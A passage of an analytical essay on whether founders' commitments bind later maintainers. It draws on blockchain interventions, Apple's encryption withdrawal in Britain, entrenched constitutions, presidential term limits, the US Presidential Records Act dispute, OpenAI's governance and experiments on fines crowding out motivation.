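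The validators' software already had a setting for refusing transactions from listed addresses. A transaction on Sui needs approval from validators who hold two-thirds of the staked coins, so validators who hold slightly more than a third can block it. In the same way, four of the registry's nine keepers were able to block a correction that needed six signatures. The two-thirds requirement protects users well against a few validators approving a false transfer, but it makes a freeze easier.

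Returning the frozen money required a change to the software, because the coins could not otherwise be moved without their holder's key. At Cetus's request, the validators held a public vote, weighted by stake. By 29 May, validators with more than 90% of the stake had voted yes. The Sui Foundation, which supports the network, abstained. The new software let a recovery address move the attacker's coins to an account that Cetus, the foundation and a security firm controlled jointly. Cetus reopened in June, using this money, its own reserves and a loan from the foundation.

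Ethereum's operators had taken 33 days to do something similar, and their decision produced a second ledger. Sui's validators decided in a week without creating a lasting rival ledger. The victims of the theft had good reason to be pleased, but users who want protection from the validators learned that validators holding a little over a third of the stake can freeze a user's coins, and that an agreed software change can move them.

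### Bitcoin: a dispute over defaults

The Bitcoin dispute was about what the ledger is for. A transaction can carry a short piece of data unrelated to payment, such as a message or a document's fingerprint. For years, Bitcoin Core, the program most operators run, passed on at most about 80 bytes of such data per transaction by default. In 2025, its developers decided to raise the default limit to 100,000 bytes. They argued that people were already getting round the old limit, sometimes in ways that burdened the network more, and that miners accepted large transactions sent to them directly. Opponents replied that Bitcoin is a money system and that operators had never agreed to store strangers' files, some of which might be illegal.

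Core released the change in October 2025 as part of version 30. Operators could still restore a lower limit in the settings, and nobody had to install the new version. Many opponents switched to Bitcoin Knots, a rival program maintained by Luke Dashjr that filters such data more strictly. Knots grew from a tiny share of the network's visible nodes at the start of 2025 to more than a fifth by autumn.

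These operators could control what their own computers passed on, but they had little influence over what reached the ledger, because filtering works only if almost everyone does it. A node normally sends transactions through eight outgoing connections. If a fifth of the network filters large data, the chance that all eight connections lead to nodes that filter is 0.2⁸, or about three in a million. If four-fifths of the network filters it, the chance is still only 17%, and a sender who fails can try other nodes or send the transaction directly to a miner.

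Some opponents then proposed changing the rules for valid blocks to bar miners from including large pieces of data for about a year. This proposal, later numbered BIP-110, needed support from 55% of the mining power to take effect in the ordinary way, but very few miners backed it in early 2026. Supporters could still enforce the stricter rule on their own computers, but if most miners ignored it, those supporters would end up on a separate ledger.

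Both sides thus found it easier to change a default than a rule. The Core developers could change what most new installations did, and their opponents could leave Core, without asking anyone. Neither could make the other adopt a new rule for valid blocks. The dispute is a weaker test of a broken promise than the other cases, because the two sides disagreed about whether keeping such data out was ever part of Bitcoin's promise.

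### Apple in Britain: a promise withdrawn

Apple's Advanced Data Protection, introduced in 2022, is an optional setting that end-to-end encrypts most of what a user stores on Apple's servers, including photos, notes and phone backups. Only the user's devices hold the keys.

In February 2025, the *Washington Post* reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to such data for users anywhere in the world. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows these orders and forbids recipients to disclose them. On 21 February, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. It said it had never built a back door into its products and never would.

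Apple said it could not turn off optional end-to-end encryption for British customers who already used it, because only they held the keys. Instead, it would give them a period to turn it off themselves if they wanted to keep their accounts. Passwords and health data stayed end-to-end encrypted because Apple protects them that way by default. So the software kept Apple from reading what people had already stored, but it could not make Apple keep offering the service.

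Apple challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In April 2025, the tribunal rejected the government's request to keep even the existence of the case secret. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the government had issued a new order, limited to British users' data. Apple said it still could not offer the setting in Britain.

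This case is evidence against the view that shared values are enough. As far as anyone can tell, Apple's managers valued the promise, fought for it in court and refused to break it secretly. British users lost the protection anyway, because one identifiable company supplied it and a government could threaten that company.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Whose agreement a breach needed | What was at stake | Legal pressure | Ease of coordination | Result |
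|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO | Most miners, exchanges and users | 50 to 60 million dollars | None | Moderate: 27 days' notice and one dominant program | Transfer forced, minority ledger survived |
| Tornado Cash | One builder to delay, most validators to exclude | Access to the ledger | Strong, from the US | Easy for builders, hard for validators | Short delays |
| Sui | A third of the stake to freeze | 162 million dollars | None | Easy: about a hundred validators and a ready-made setting | Coins frozen, then recovered |
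| Bitcoin data | Core developers for the default, most miners for a new rule | The ledger's purpose | None | Easy for the default, hard for a rule | Default changed |
| Apple | One company | Privacy of stored data | Strong, from Britain | No coordination needed | Protection withdrawn |

Breaches were generally slower and less complete when there were more independent maintainers. But a system with many machines may depend on only a few independent decisions. Ethereum had a great many nodes in 2016, and most of them followed the default in one program. The registry would have the same problem if nine keepers all signed whatever the same clerk gave them.

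A large theft makes agreement easier because many maintainers lose money or fear that the whole system will lose value. It also gives them a clear victim and a fixed sum to return. The Bitcoin dispute had no clear victim or fixed sum, and it dragged on. Legal pressure mainly affects people and companies that a government can find. It quickly changed what Apple and the large relays did, but had little effect on validators who were anonymous or abroad.

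Five cases are too few to tell how much each of these factors matters. Sui had fewer validators than Ethereum, a larger sum at stake and a ready-made way to freeze coins, and any of these might explain why it acted faster.

The abandoned freeze of June 2016 is the best evidence here that software can bind people who can rewrite it. Most of the miners seem to have wanted the freeze and no law prevented it, but they gave it up because it would have exposed their own network to attack. Three weeks later, enough of the same people still wanted the money returned that they found another way, a hard fork, which is the best evidence against that view. The software had changed the method and the timing, and perhaps also the consequences, because the hard fork split the network.

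FOCIL could provide a cleaner test if it comes into use and a government again imposes sanctions on a contract. Suppose builders of 80% of the blocks refuse the contract's transactions, roughly as in 2022, but the transactions now go through without delay. The builders' attitudes would be much the same and only the software would differ, so we could attribute the result to the software. If validators responded by ignoring the lists or removing the rule, that would support the view that a commitment lasts only while enough of its maintainers want it.

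Famous cases are also a poor sample. People remember The DAO because the maintainers intervened and the network split. In a 2024 study of Ethereum's governance for the investment firm Galaxy, Kim counted 19 hard forks in eight years, of which only the DAO fork led to a major lasting split. Kim thinks another such split is unlikely, partly because so many financial services now depend on a single Ethereum. Thousands of smaller thefts led to no intervention and are seldom written about, so a reader who knows only the famous cases will overestimate how often maintainers override their software.

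The opposite error is also possible. The British order became public only because someone leaked it. If a company quietly complied with a similar order, its customers would still believe the promise held, and its case would not appear on any list.

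## Do entrenched legal rules bind officials who reject them?

Unlike a running program, a law has no effect unless somebody applies it. If all the officials who have to apply it reject the commitment it expresses, it may not matter how firmly the founders wrote that commitment into a constitution or charter.

In *The Federalist 48* (1788), Madison asked whether Americans could trust "parchment barriers" to keep each branch of government within its limits. One of his examples was Pennsylvania, whose constitution required the legislature to print public bills so that people could consider them before the final vote. In 1783 and 1784, an elected Council of Censors checked whether the state's government had obeyed the constitution and found that the legislature had broken the printing rule many times. The censors could recommend that the legislature repeal the offending laws but could not strike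 them down.

### Who has to act

A supermajority rule raises the number of votes a change needs. It works only if somebody refuses to accept as law a change that gets too few votes, and only if the people who want the change can't alter who votes.

South Africa's first constitution, the South Africa Act of 1909, protected the voting rights of people in the Cape Province whom the government classed as Coloured. Parliament could remove those rights only by a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together. In 1951, the National Party government lacked that majority, so it passed a law by ordinary majority that moved these voters to a separate roll. The country's highest court struck the law down the next year, along with a second law that made Parliament the judge of such cases. In 1955, the government enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89 and filled the new seats with supporters. The government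 got its two-thirds majority in 1956, and the court, which it had also enlarged, accepted the result. The entrenched rule delayed the government by five years, and it did so only because the judges were willing to enforce it.

The same trick would work at the registry. Suppose that changing a founding promise takes two-thirds of the keepers, but a simple majority can decide how many keepers there are. Five of the nine want to close the records, one short of the six they need. They vote to enlarge the board to fifteen and appoint six friends. They now have eleven votes and need only ten. New Zealand's law has a simpler gap. Changing the voting age takes a referendum or three-quarters of the members of parliament, but an ordinary majority could repeal the section that imposes this requirement.

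The eternity clause in Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's 1949 constitution, bars any amendment that affects certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states. It applies even if every member of parliament votes for the amendment. But to enforce it, somebody with the right to sue has to take the amendment to the Federal Constitutional Court, the judges have to find a violation, and other officials have to treat the amendment as void. Article 146 also allows a new constitution to replace the Basic Law, including the eternity clause.

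A court can do this job only if the people it restrains can't easily replace its judges. For decades, an ordinary majority in the German parliament could have changed the number of constitutional judges or the length of their terms. In December 2024, after governments in Poland and Hungary had taken control of their constitutional courts, parliament amended the Basic Law to include the number of judges, their twelve-year terms and the ban on re-election. It did not add the rule that a new judge needs two-thirds of the votes, which stayed in an ordinary statute.

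Private founders can tie property to a stated purpose through a charitable trust or a foundation. A court can stop managers who depart from that purpose, but in the United States members of the public who benefit from a charity usually cannot sue. Enforcement falls mainly to the state's attorney general, who has many other duties and may agree with the managers. The collector Albert Barnes, for example, ordered in his trust deed that his paintings stay exactly where they hung, in a gallery outside Philadelphia. His foundation later ran short of money, and its trustees asked to move the collection to the city centre. The attorney general supported them, and a judge approved the move in 2004. When local people tried to reopen the case, the judge ruled that they had no right to do so.

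### Constitutions and rights across countries

We can't tell from these cases how often legal rules hold. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, studied more than 900 constitutions written since 1789. They estimated the risk that a country would replace its constitution in any given year, and how that risk varied with events such as coups and with the constitution's design. They put a constitution's life expectancy at about 19 years.

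Constitutions tended to last longer if many groups had helped to write them, if they were detailed and if they were fairly easy to amend. The last finding counts against founders locking everything, because people who cannot amend a constitution may discard it. But a constitution that survives through frequent amendment may no longer contain the promise its founders cared about most, so the study is better evidence of how long documents last than of how long commitments do.

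*How Constitutional Rights Matter* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2020) uses statistics, surveys and case studies to compare the rights in countries' constitutions with how governments behave. In an earlier article, Chilton and Versteeg had tested six political rights across 186 countries. Writing down a right to free expression or free movement, or a ban on torture, was not associated with better treatment. But governments tended to show more respect for rights that people exercise through organisations, such as unions, political parties and religious groups, where constitutions protected those rights.

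Their explanation is that an organisation can defend its own right. A union has members, money and lawyers, and can call a strike if the government tries to ban it, while a person tortured by the police usually has none of these. An organisation also helps with the coordination problem that Weingast described, because its members have already agreed on whom to follow when a breach occurs. On this account, the registry's founders would do better to give the right to inspect the books to a landowners' association than to each landowner separately.

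Such comparisons can be confounded, because countries that write strong rules may already value what the rules protect. Suppose officials value free unions in 60 countries and not in 40 others, and that 50 of the 60 write union rights into their constitutions but only 10 of the 40 do. Suppose the clause has no effect, and unions are free in 90% of the countries whose officials value them and 20% of the rest. In total, 60 countries would have the clause, and unions would be free in 47 of them (78%), compared with 15 of the 40 countries without it (38%). A researcher who compared only these two rates would wrongly attribute the gap of about 40 percentage points to the clause.

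Researchers can control for differences such as wealth and democracy, or follow a country before and after it adopts a right. Neither method fully isolates the right's effect, because countries often adopt new rights just after a government with different values takes over. A constitutional ban on torture can also look less effective than it is if a country adopts it because its police have a history of torture.

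The contrast between the two kinds of rights is harder to explain by saying that constitutions merely record what officials already value, because the clauses on free speech should then look effective too. But a strong union movement might both win a constitutional clause and be able to protect itself without it. Chilton and Versteeg's results therefore fit the view that organisations make rights effective, but they are weaker evidence of how much the written clause adds.

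### Presidents at the end of their terms

Presidential term limits are a good test of whether legal rules bind officials, because the limit is usually a number and the president often wants to break it. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) examined every country with such limits since 2000, apart from some very small or unusual ones. They found 234 times, in 106 countries, when a president's last permitted term was due to end. For each country, they wrote a memo on whether the president had tried to stay, how, and with what result.

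They counted 60 attempts and report that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay on. (Sixty is only about a quarter of 234, so the one-third figure presumably leaves out presidents who died or lost office early.) Leaving out the strongest democracies raises the share to about half. The table gives the main method in each attempt.

| How the president tried to stay | Attempts | Successes |
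|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
| Getting courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor he could control | 6 | 2 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution, although an earlier study found nine who did so between 1870 and 1993. Most of the 60 changed their method to suit the rules, like the Ethereum developers who gave up a freeze and then chose a fork. Paul Kagame's supporters in Rwanda collected 3.6 million signatures, won the required three-quarters of both houses of parliament and then won a referendum with almost 99% of the vote. Kagame announced only afterwards that he would run again.

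Courts rarely stopped presidents who tried to stay in office. The only national court to do so was Colombia's, which blocked Álvaro Uribe's attempt to win a third term in 2010, after he had secured a second by amending the constitution. Niger's constitutional court tried to stop a president but failed. In 12 of the 40 successful cases (30%), courts helped the president stay. Public resistance stopped most of the attempts that failed. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their parliaments. In Zambia, Frederick Chiluba withdrew a bill the day before its introduction because he thought he might lose.

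Constitutional amendments probably attract resistance because people know about them in advance. The stakes are clear, and parties, churches, unions and students can all oppose the same vote. This fits both Weingast's model and Chilton and Versteeg's findings about organisations. It also suggests that the written limit helped even where judges did not, because it forced the president to ask publicly for a change.

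The success rates do not show which methods work best, because presidents choose the method that suits their strength. Of the 40 proposed amendments, 16 sought to abolish term limits entirely, and all 16 passed. Of the other 24, most of which asked for less, only nine passed. Asking for more surely did not improve a president's chances. As Versteeg and colleagues suggest, the presidents who asked for unlimited terms were probably the most powerful.

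The count also misses an unknown number of presidents whom the rule deterred. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to stay in office but never tried because he knew he would fail. He is not among the 60, although he may be the clearest example of a leader whom the limit bound against his wishes.

Officials who reject a rule may be more likely to obey it if it demands less of them. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a limit that makes them leave office only temporarily, because they can hope to return. While they are away, their rivals have a chance to grow stronger.

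### A records law that a president's lawyers disowned

Until the 1970s, American presidents owned their papers. When Richard Nixon resigned in 1974, he made an agreement that would have let him keep more than 40 million pages of records and eventually destroy the tapes of his conversations. Congress passed a law to seize them. Because the papers had been Nixon's property, the government later paid his estate $18 million, according to *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Presidential Records Act of 1978 avoided this problem by making future presidents' official records public property before anyone created them.

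Under the Act, presidents and their staff must document their official decisions and preserve the records. Staff who use a private messaging service for official business must copy the message to an official account within 20 days. A president who wants to discard records must first ask for the written views of the Archivist of the United States, who runs the National Archives. If the Archivist notifies Congress, the president must wait at least 60 days before discarding them. After a president leaves office, the Archivist takes custody of the records. The public can usually request them after five years, though a president can keep some categories closed for twelve.

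These duties are detailed, but few people can enforce them during a presidency. The president has sole control of the records until he leaves office, and after the 60 days he can destroy any of them. The Archivist can object but can't veto the destruction, and the president can dismiss the Archivist, as Donald Trump did in February 2025.

A separate statute, the Federal Records Act of 1950, covers government departments. If a department's records are at risk, its head and the Archivist are supposed to ask the attorney general to act. In March 2025, senior officials discussed a coming attack on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a messaging app, after one of them had accidentally added a journalist to the group. Some of the messages were set to delete automatically. American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued. By then the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, who had been in the Signal group, was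 also the acting Archivist. In June, a judge ordered him to ask the attorney general to prevent further losses, but doubted that similar action could recover messages already deleted.

The larger dispute began on 1 April 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the whole Presidential Records Act unconstitutional and wrote that the president "need not further comply with its dictates". The executive branch customarily treats the office's opinions as binding. The office argued mainly that the Constitution gives Congress no power over presidential papers, which presidents had owned for most of the country's history. The Congressional Research Service replied that the office had overlooked what may be Congress's best source of authority, its power to make rules for federal property.

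The next day, the White House's chief lawyer told staff to keep their emails and documents and take nothing with them when they left. But staff had to save text messages only if these were the sole record of a decision or contained unique information, and the guidance left out the Act's procedure for discarding records. Much of what had been a legal duty became an office policy, which the White House could change at any time. At a hearing on 13 May, a government lawyer could not say whether the White House would follow the Act before disposing of records, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Judge Challenges DOJ On Trump Records Act Defiance*.

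Historians and watchdog groups had sued within weeks. On 20 May, in *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the Act was probably constitutional. He accepted the argument about federal property. He also thought the burden on the president was modest, since presidents had complied for almost 50 years and the new guidance voluntarily imposed similar duties. He found a substantial risk that the White House was failing to keep records made on personal devices, records the president or vice president made themselves, and records the president threw away.

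One of his two orders, *Freedom of the Press Foundation v. Trump* (Bates, 2026), required the White House Office, the vice president's office and the president's chief of staff to comply fully with the Act from 26 May and to report to the court within days on what they had done. Neither order was directed at Trump or Vice President JD Vance personally, so both depend on staff, who may have to choose between obeying a judge and obeying their employer if the president tells them to discard something. Anything he discards himself is much harder to police.

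The government appealed, and three judges heard the case on 16 October. The judges pressed the government's lawyer to name a limit on a president's authority over his work documents, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December. Michael Edney, a lawyer who served under George W. Bush, told NPR in *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) that he thought the administration wanted the Supreme Court to decide.

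The law did bind staff in this case. Within eight weeks of the Justice Department's opinion, a court ordered staff who had been told that the Act was void to follow it. The order required private groups with a right to sue, a judge who did not depend on the president for his job, and a written rule clear enough to enforce. Earlier presidents' long record of compliance is weaker evidence that the law binds. Former National Archives and Records Administration officials (2026) told the appeals court that the Act imposes only a minimal burden, and if they are right, most presidents had little reason to break it. The record was also not perfect, since prosecutors charged Trump in 2023 over classified documents he kept after his first term. A judge threw out that case because of how the prosecutor had been appointed, and the Justice Department dropped it after Trump won re-election.

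Self-interest gives presidents only a limited reason to keep the promise. John Bellinger, a former adviser to Bush, told NPR that Bush's staff consulted Bill Clinton's papers to learn what foreign leaders had said to Clinton. But a president can use his predecessors' records without keeping his own for the next president.

Congress could have defended its law more forcefully. Point of Order's *OLC's Attack on the Presidential Records Act* (2026) reports that when Bush reinterpreted the Act in comparatively minor ways, members of both parties objected, held several hearings and introduced a bill to reverse him. In August, 106 Members of Congress (2026) filed a brief supporting the court order. They make up about a fifth of Congress, and their brief isn't binding.

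### OpenAI and its nonprofit

A founder can also use law to hold a private organisation to its purpose. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit meant to develop artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity. In 2019, it created a company to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose rules capped investors' returns, at first at 100 times their investment.

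OpenAI's board used its legal power in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Although nobody had questioned the board's right to dismiss him, it lost because the organisation could not run without its staff, who were also maintainers.

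In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, had the power to challenge the plan. After talks with both, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' profits. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns. The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors, who must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. Delaware's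 attorney general agreed not to object on terms that include these safeguards, and can go to court if OpenAI breaks them.

The legal purpose had some force here because two officials outside the organisation were willing to use it. They helped preserve the nonprofit's control but not the limit on profits. At the time of the restructuring, almost all the Foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. Whether the Foundation's control protects the mission depends on those directors and on how they interpret "benefit".

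### When the words stay the same

Tan, Langenkamp and colleagues (2024), in *The Constitutions of Web3*, found the same difficulty in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are online communities that run partly on smart contracts. The DAO of 2016 was an early one. They collected governance documents from 19 DAOs and recorded the goals, values and rights in each. The values "open", "inclusive", "free" and "decentralization" stood out, but the communities used these words in different senses. Some, for example, took decentralisation to mean resisting the power of corporations but not the power of their own founders.

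The documents defined rights more precisely and uniformly than values. A right to leave, for example, usually included taking one's assets. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because a programmer has to specify a right exactly before a smart contract can enforce it. They also offer a more ordinary explanation, that many communities copied one another's documents.

The study compares different communities, so it does not show that any one community changed what it meant by a word. But if people who write "open" at about the same time can mean different things by it, so can founders and successors who inherit their text. At the registry, the founders may have meant that anyone can read the books without giving a reason. Later keepers could still call the records open if they admitted readers by appointment and charged 200 dollars a visit.

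Precise wording helps less when officials choose who interprets it. Bolivia's 2009 constitution allowed a president two consecutive terms. In 2016, voters narrowly rejected an amendment that would have let Evo Morales run again. The next year, the country's constitutional court, whose judges were sympathetic to Morales, set the limit aside, ruling that it violated the human right to stand for office. In 2023, the court had different judges and ruled that there was no human right to indefinite re-election, although the article had not been amended.

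Judges can also narrow an entrenched rule without being politically allied with anyone. In 1968, West Germany amended the Basic Law so that the state could intercept private communications without telling the people affected, and could replace court review with review by a body that parliament appointed. Critics argued that this violated the eternity clause. In 1970, five of the eight judges who heard the case upheld the amendment, reasoning that the clause forbids abandoning basic principles but allows some modifications of them. The three dissenters, applying the same text, thought this reading protected too little.

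Tan and colleagues recommend that a constitution explain each value or right, often with an example. The registry's founders could write, for instance, that even correcting a misspelt name in an old entry counts as altering it. A later keeper could still correct the name in place, but he would have to contradict an example that his colleagues, the landowners and a judge could read.

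## Do rules and penalties weaken the values they protect?

A founder who has worded a promise carefully will usually want to back it with a penalty. In Hindriks's exam honour code, fear of sanctions adds to the students' own regard for the code. But some economists think a penalty can also weaken a person's own motive to comply, an effect they call crowding out.

Suppose students stay honest only if their regard for the code and the sanctions for breaking it add up to more than 10. At a university without sanctions, regard is 9, so the university adds sanctions of 4. If regard stayed at 9, the total would be 13 and the students would stop cheating. But if the sanctions turn honesty from a point of honour into a way to stay out of trouble, regard might fall by 40%, to 5.4. The total would then be 9.4, and the students would still cheat. Sanctions of 5 would be enough, but the university could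 never safely drop them, because dropping them would leave regard of 5.4, not the original 9.

### The charge against designing for knaves

The economist Bruno Frey turned this into an objection to Hume's maxim in *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues*. He argues that laws which express distrust of citizens and politicians may destroy their goodwill towards the state, so a constitution should convey trust as well as being strict enough to deter exploitation. Brennan and Buchanan, using the example of monopolists, argued that designers should plan for the worst because harm grows faster than misconduct. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) raise the same objection to this argument, which takes the number of selfish people as given. If strict rules make more people selfish, planning for the worst helps to bring it about.

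Frey had some evidence that money can displace civic motives. In 1993, he and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss district whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby, and 51% said yes. When the interviewers added that parliament would compensate each resident, only 25% said yes.

Samuel Bowles, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes the broader case in his book *The Moral Economy*. Kranton (2021), who reviewed it, quotes his view that "incentives cannot alone provide the foundations of good governance". He would keep incentives, and thinks careful designers can make them and people's values reinforce each other. In a manuscript on the same theme, Bowles calls the habit of designing for knaves "Machiavelli's mistake", because Machiavelli also told lawgivers to presume that all men are wicked.

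*In defense of knavish constitutions* replies that politics turns people into knaves under any constitution, and that constitutions with strict constraints cultivate virtue better than those without them. The first point doesn't justify strict rules if the rules make matters worse. The second directly contradicts Frey. Experiments can test something close to it by comparing how people behave after living with a penalty and after living without one.

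### When a fine reads as a price

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with the children of late parents. For *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late parents for four weeks in 1998. Six randomly chosen centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (just under 3 dollars) for each child collected at least ten minutes late, and dropped it at the start of week 17 without giving a reason. The table shows the average number of late collections per centre per week.

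| | Weeks 1 to 4, no fine | Weeks 5 to 16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17 to 20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never had it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. The six centres looked after about 200 children, so the share of late collections rose from about 5% to about 10%, and most parents were still punctual.

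People often explain this by guilt. Parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and now they were buying extra care for less than a babysitter's hourly rate. But Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents could only guess what would happen if they abused the teachers' patience. Suppose being late saves a father trouble worth 30 shekels, and he thinks each late arrival carries a 2% chance that the centre will expel his child, which would cost him 2,000. The expected cost is 40, so he comes on time. When the centre introduces the fine, he concludes that 10 shekels is the worst he faces and starts coming late. When the fine ends, he has no reason to fear expulsion again, so he keeps coming late even though his values haven't changed.

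Both explanations give the registry's founders a reason to avoid a small fixed fine for altering an entry, but the remedies differ. If the fine removes keepers' guilt, the founders should make clear that they are condemning the act, not charging for it. If keepers learn from the fine how little they have to fear, the founders should keep dismissal available as a further penalty.

The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine did both when it introduced fines for late collection at its 32 after-school centres in 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) report in *La construction d'une sanction* that parents, staff and councillors had spent a year designing the scheme. The fine was 1 to 10 euros per quarter-hour, depending on the family's income, and the town could exclude the children of persistent offenders. The town's messages to parents stressed the staff's own family lives rather than the cost to the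 town. Late collections fell by about 40%, from an estimated 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013.

This is weaker evidence than the Haifa study because the town had no comparison group. The 2012 figure is extrapolated from the 11 centres with usable records. Across those centres, lateness fell by 42% between the first five months of 2012 and the same months of 2013, but it rose in three of them. Since the town changed the size of the fine, the process and the message at once, nobody can say which change mattered.

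Other tests have also failed to reproduce the Haifa result. When researchers gave online respondents in the United States a version of the day-care story, they expected to be late less often under a fine and returned to their earlier answers once the fine ended. This suggests that fines usually deter, though it doesn't refute a field experiment, because the survey answers had no real consequences for the respondents.

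### When control signals distrust

A rule can also offend people by implying that someone expects them to misbehave. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this with pairs of participants, each made up of a principal and an agent. The agent had 120 points and decided how many to give up, and the principal received two points for each one. The principal could require a minimum contribution or leave the agent free to choose. The size of the minimum varied between groups.

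| Minimum the principal could require | Average contribution when left free | Average contribution under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 17.4 | 25.4 |

A selfish agent gives nothing unless required to, so a minimum can only increase what the principal gets from him. But most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust. The highest minimum still left principals better off, because they gained more from the selfish agents than they lost from the generous ones.

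*Hidden Costs of Control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) later found smaller losses after repeating the experiment four times at the two lower minimums, with 476 participants. Control again made some agents less generous, but the loss was usually smaller than what the principal gained from the others.

The minimum works more like software than like a fine, because it removes an option instead of punishing its use. A lock on the registry's old entries will hold no matter how much the keepers resent it. But if they do resent it, they will do worse at work the lock doesn't cover, such as answering a farmer's letter carefully or reporting a colleague.

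It seems to matter who imposes the control. When Kosfeld and Falk set a minimum of 10 themselves, agents gave considerably more than when a principal chose the same minimum. A new head keeper who introduces a rule on her first day may well insult her staff, but the same rule can hardly be a sign of distrust in them personally if the founders wrote it before any of them arrived.

An experiment by Fehr and Rockenbach (2003) supports the same conclusion. One German student, the investor, sent money to another, the trustee. The experimenters tripled the money, and the trustee decided how much to return. Some investors could threaten a fine if the trustee returned too little. For a given transfer, trustees returned the most when the investor could have made this threat but chose not to, and the least when the investor made it. Only a third of the investors with this option declined to use it,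 and they earned 50% more than those who made the threat.

*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) describes a similar experiment by Houser and colleagues. When the investor demanded a lot and the fine was small, the threat of a fine did harm even if the investor had not chosen to make it. Participants seem to have treated the fine as a price that excused selfishness, as the late parents did in the popular account of Haifa.

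### A rule can work and still crowd out

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments with more than 26,000 participants in 36 countries. Crowding out, where an incentive weakens people's own motives, was common, but 31% of the experiments showed crowding in, where an incentive strengthens them. A founder can't use these results to estimate how often a penalty would backfire, because the experiments mostly involve sharing and cooperation, where people already have generous motives that an incentive can affect.

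They also point out that people often wrongly conclude that an incentive has done no damage because behaviour improved. In an experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala, 192 German students contributed to a group project. Without a bonus, a purely selfish student would have given 25 units, but the average was 37, so generosity added 12. A large bonus for the top contributor raised what a selfish student would give to 50. The average rose to 53, so generosity now added only 3 units, about a quarter of what it had added before.

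*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011), a meta-analysis of 187 results, found that rewards raised cooperation by about 0.5 standard deviations and punishments by about 0.7. Penalties therefore usually raise cooperation while they are in force, but the average doesn't show how much they reduce goodwill or what people will do once enforcement stops.

Crowding out affects committed people most, since a selfish person has no better motive to lose. Whether a penalty is worth having therefore depends on how many of the maintainers are selfish. Suppose a selfish keeper follows the rules 40% of the time without a penalty and 90% with one, while a committed keeper's rate falls from 98% to 92%. If one of nine keepers is selfish, the penalty gains 50 percentage points from that keeper and loses a combined 48 from the other eight, so it makes almost no difference.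 If two are selfish, it gains 100 points and loses 42. On these figures, Hume's advice is right for any registry where more than one keeper in nine is selfish, even though Frey is right that the penalty makes committed keepers behave worse.

### Two experiments in Colombia

Fines have had opposite effects on people who share natural resources. *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 2000) describes a game played by 112 people who lived near forests in rural Colombia. In groups of eight, each person decided how much to take from a shared forest. Taking more benefited the individual but left less for the group. Some groups then faced a fine for taking too much, with a low chance of inspection, while others could talk before deciding. The fine did not reduce overuse for long. Villagers who faced it came to act more like the selfish players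 of economic theory, while those who could talk showed more restraint.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that Cardenas ran a similar game with 265 villagers and got a different result. Without a fine, the villagers took 44% less than selfish players would have taken. With a small fine, they took 55% less than selfish players would have under the same fine, so the fine apparently strengthened their restraint. Raising the fine made almost no difference. The organisers had announced how much extraction was best for the group, and Cardenas thought the fine drew attention to the villagers' common interest. Here too, groups that could talk did better than groups that faced fines.

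The fine in these games conveyed a message as well as costing money. A light penalty that reminds the registry's keepers why unaltered entries matter could perhaps provide much of the benefit of a heavy one, as long as the keepers care once reminded. The heavy penalty is still needed to deter a keeper who is weighing a bribe.

### What people learn from living under rules

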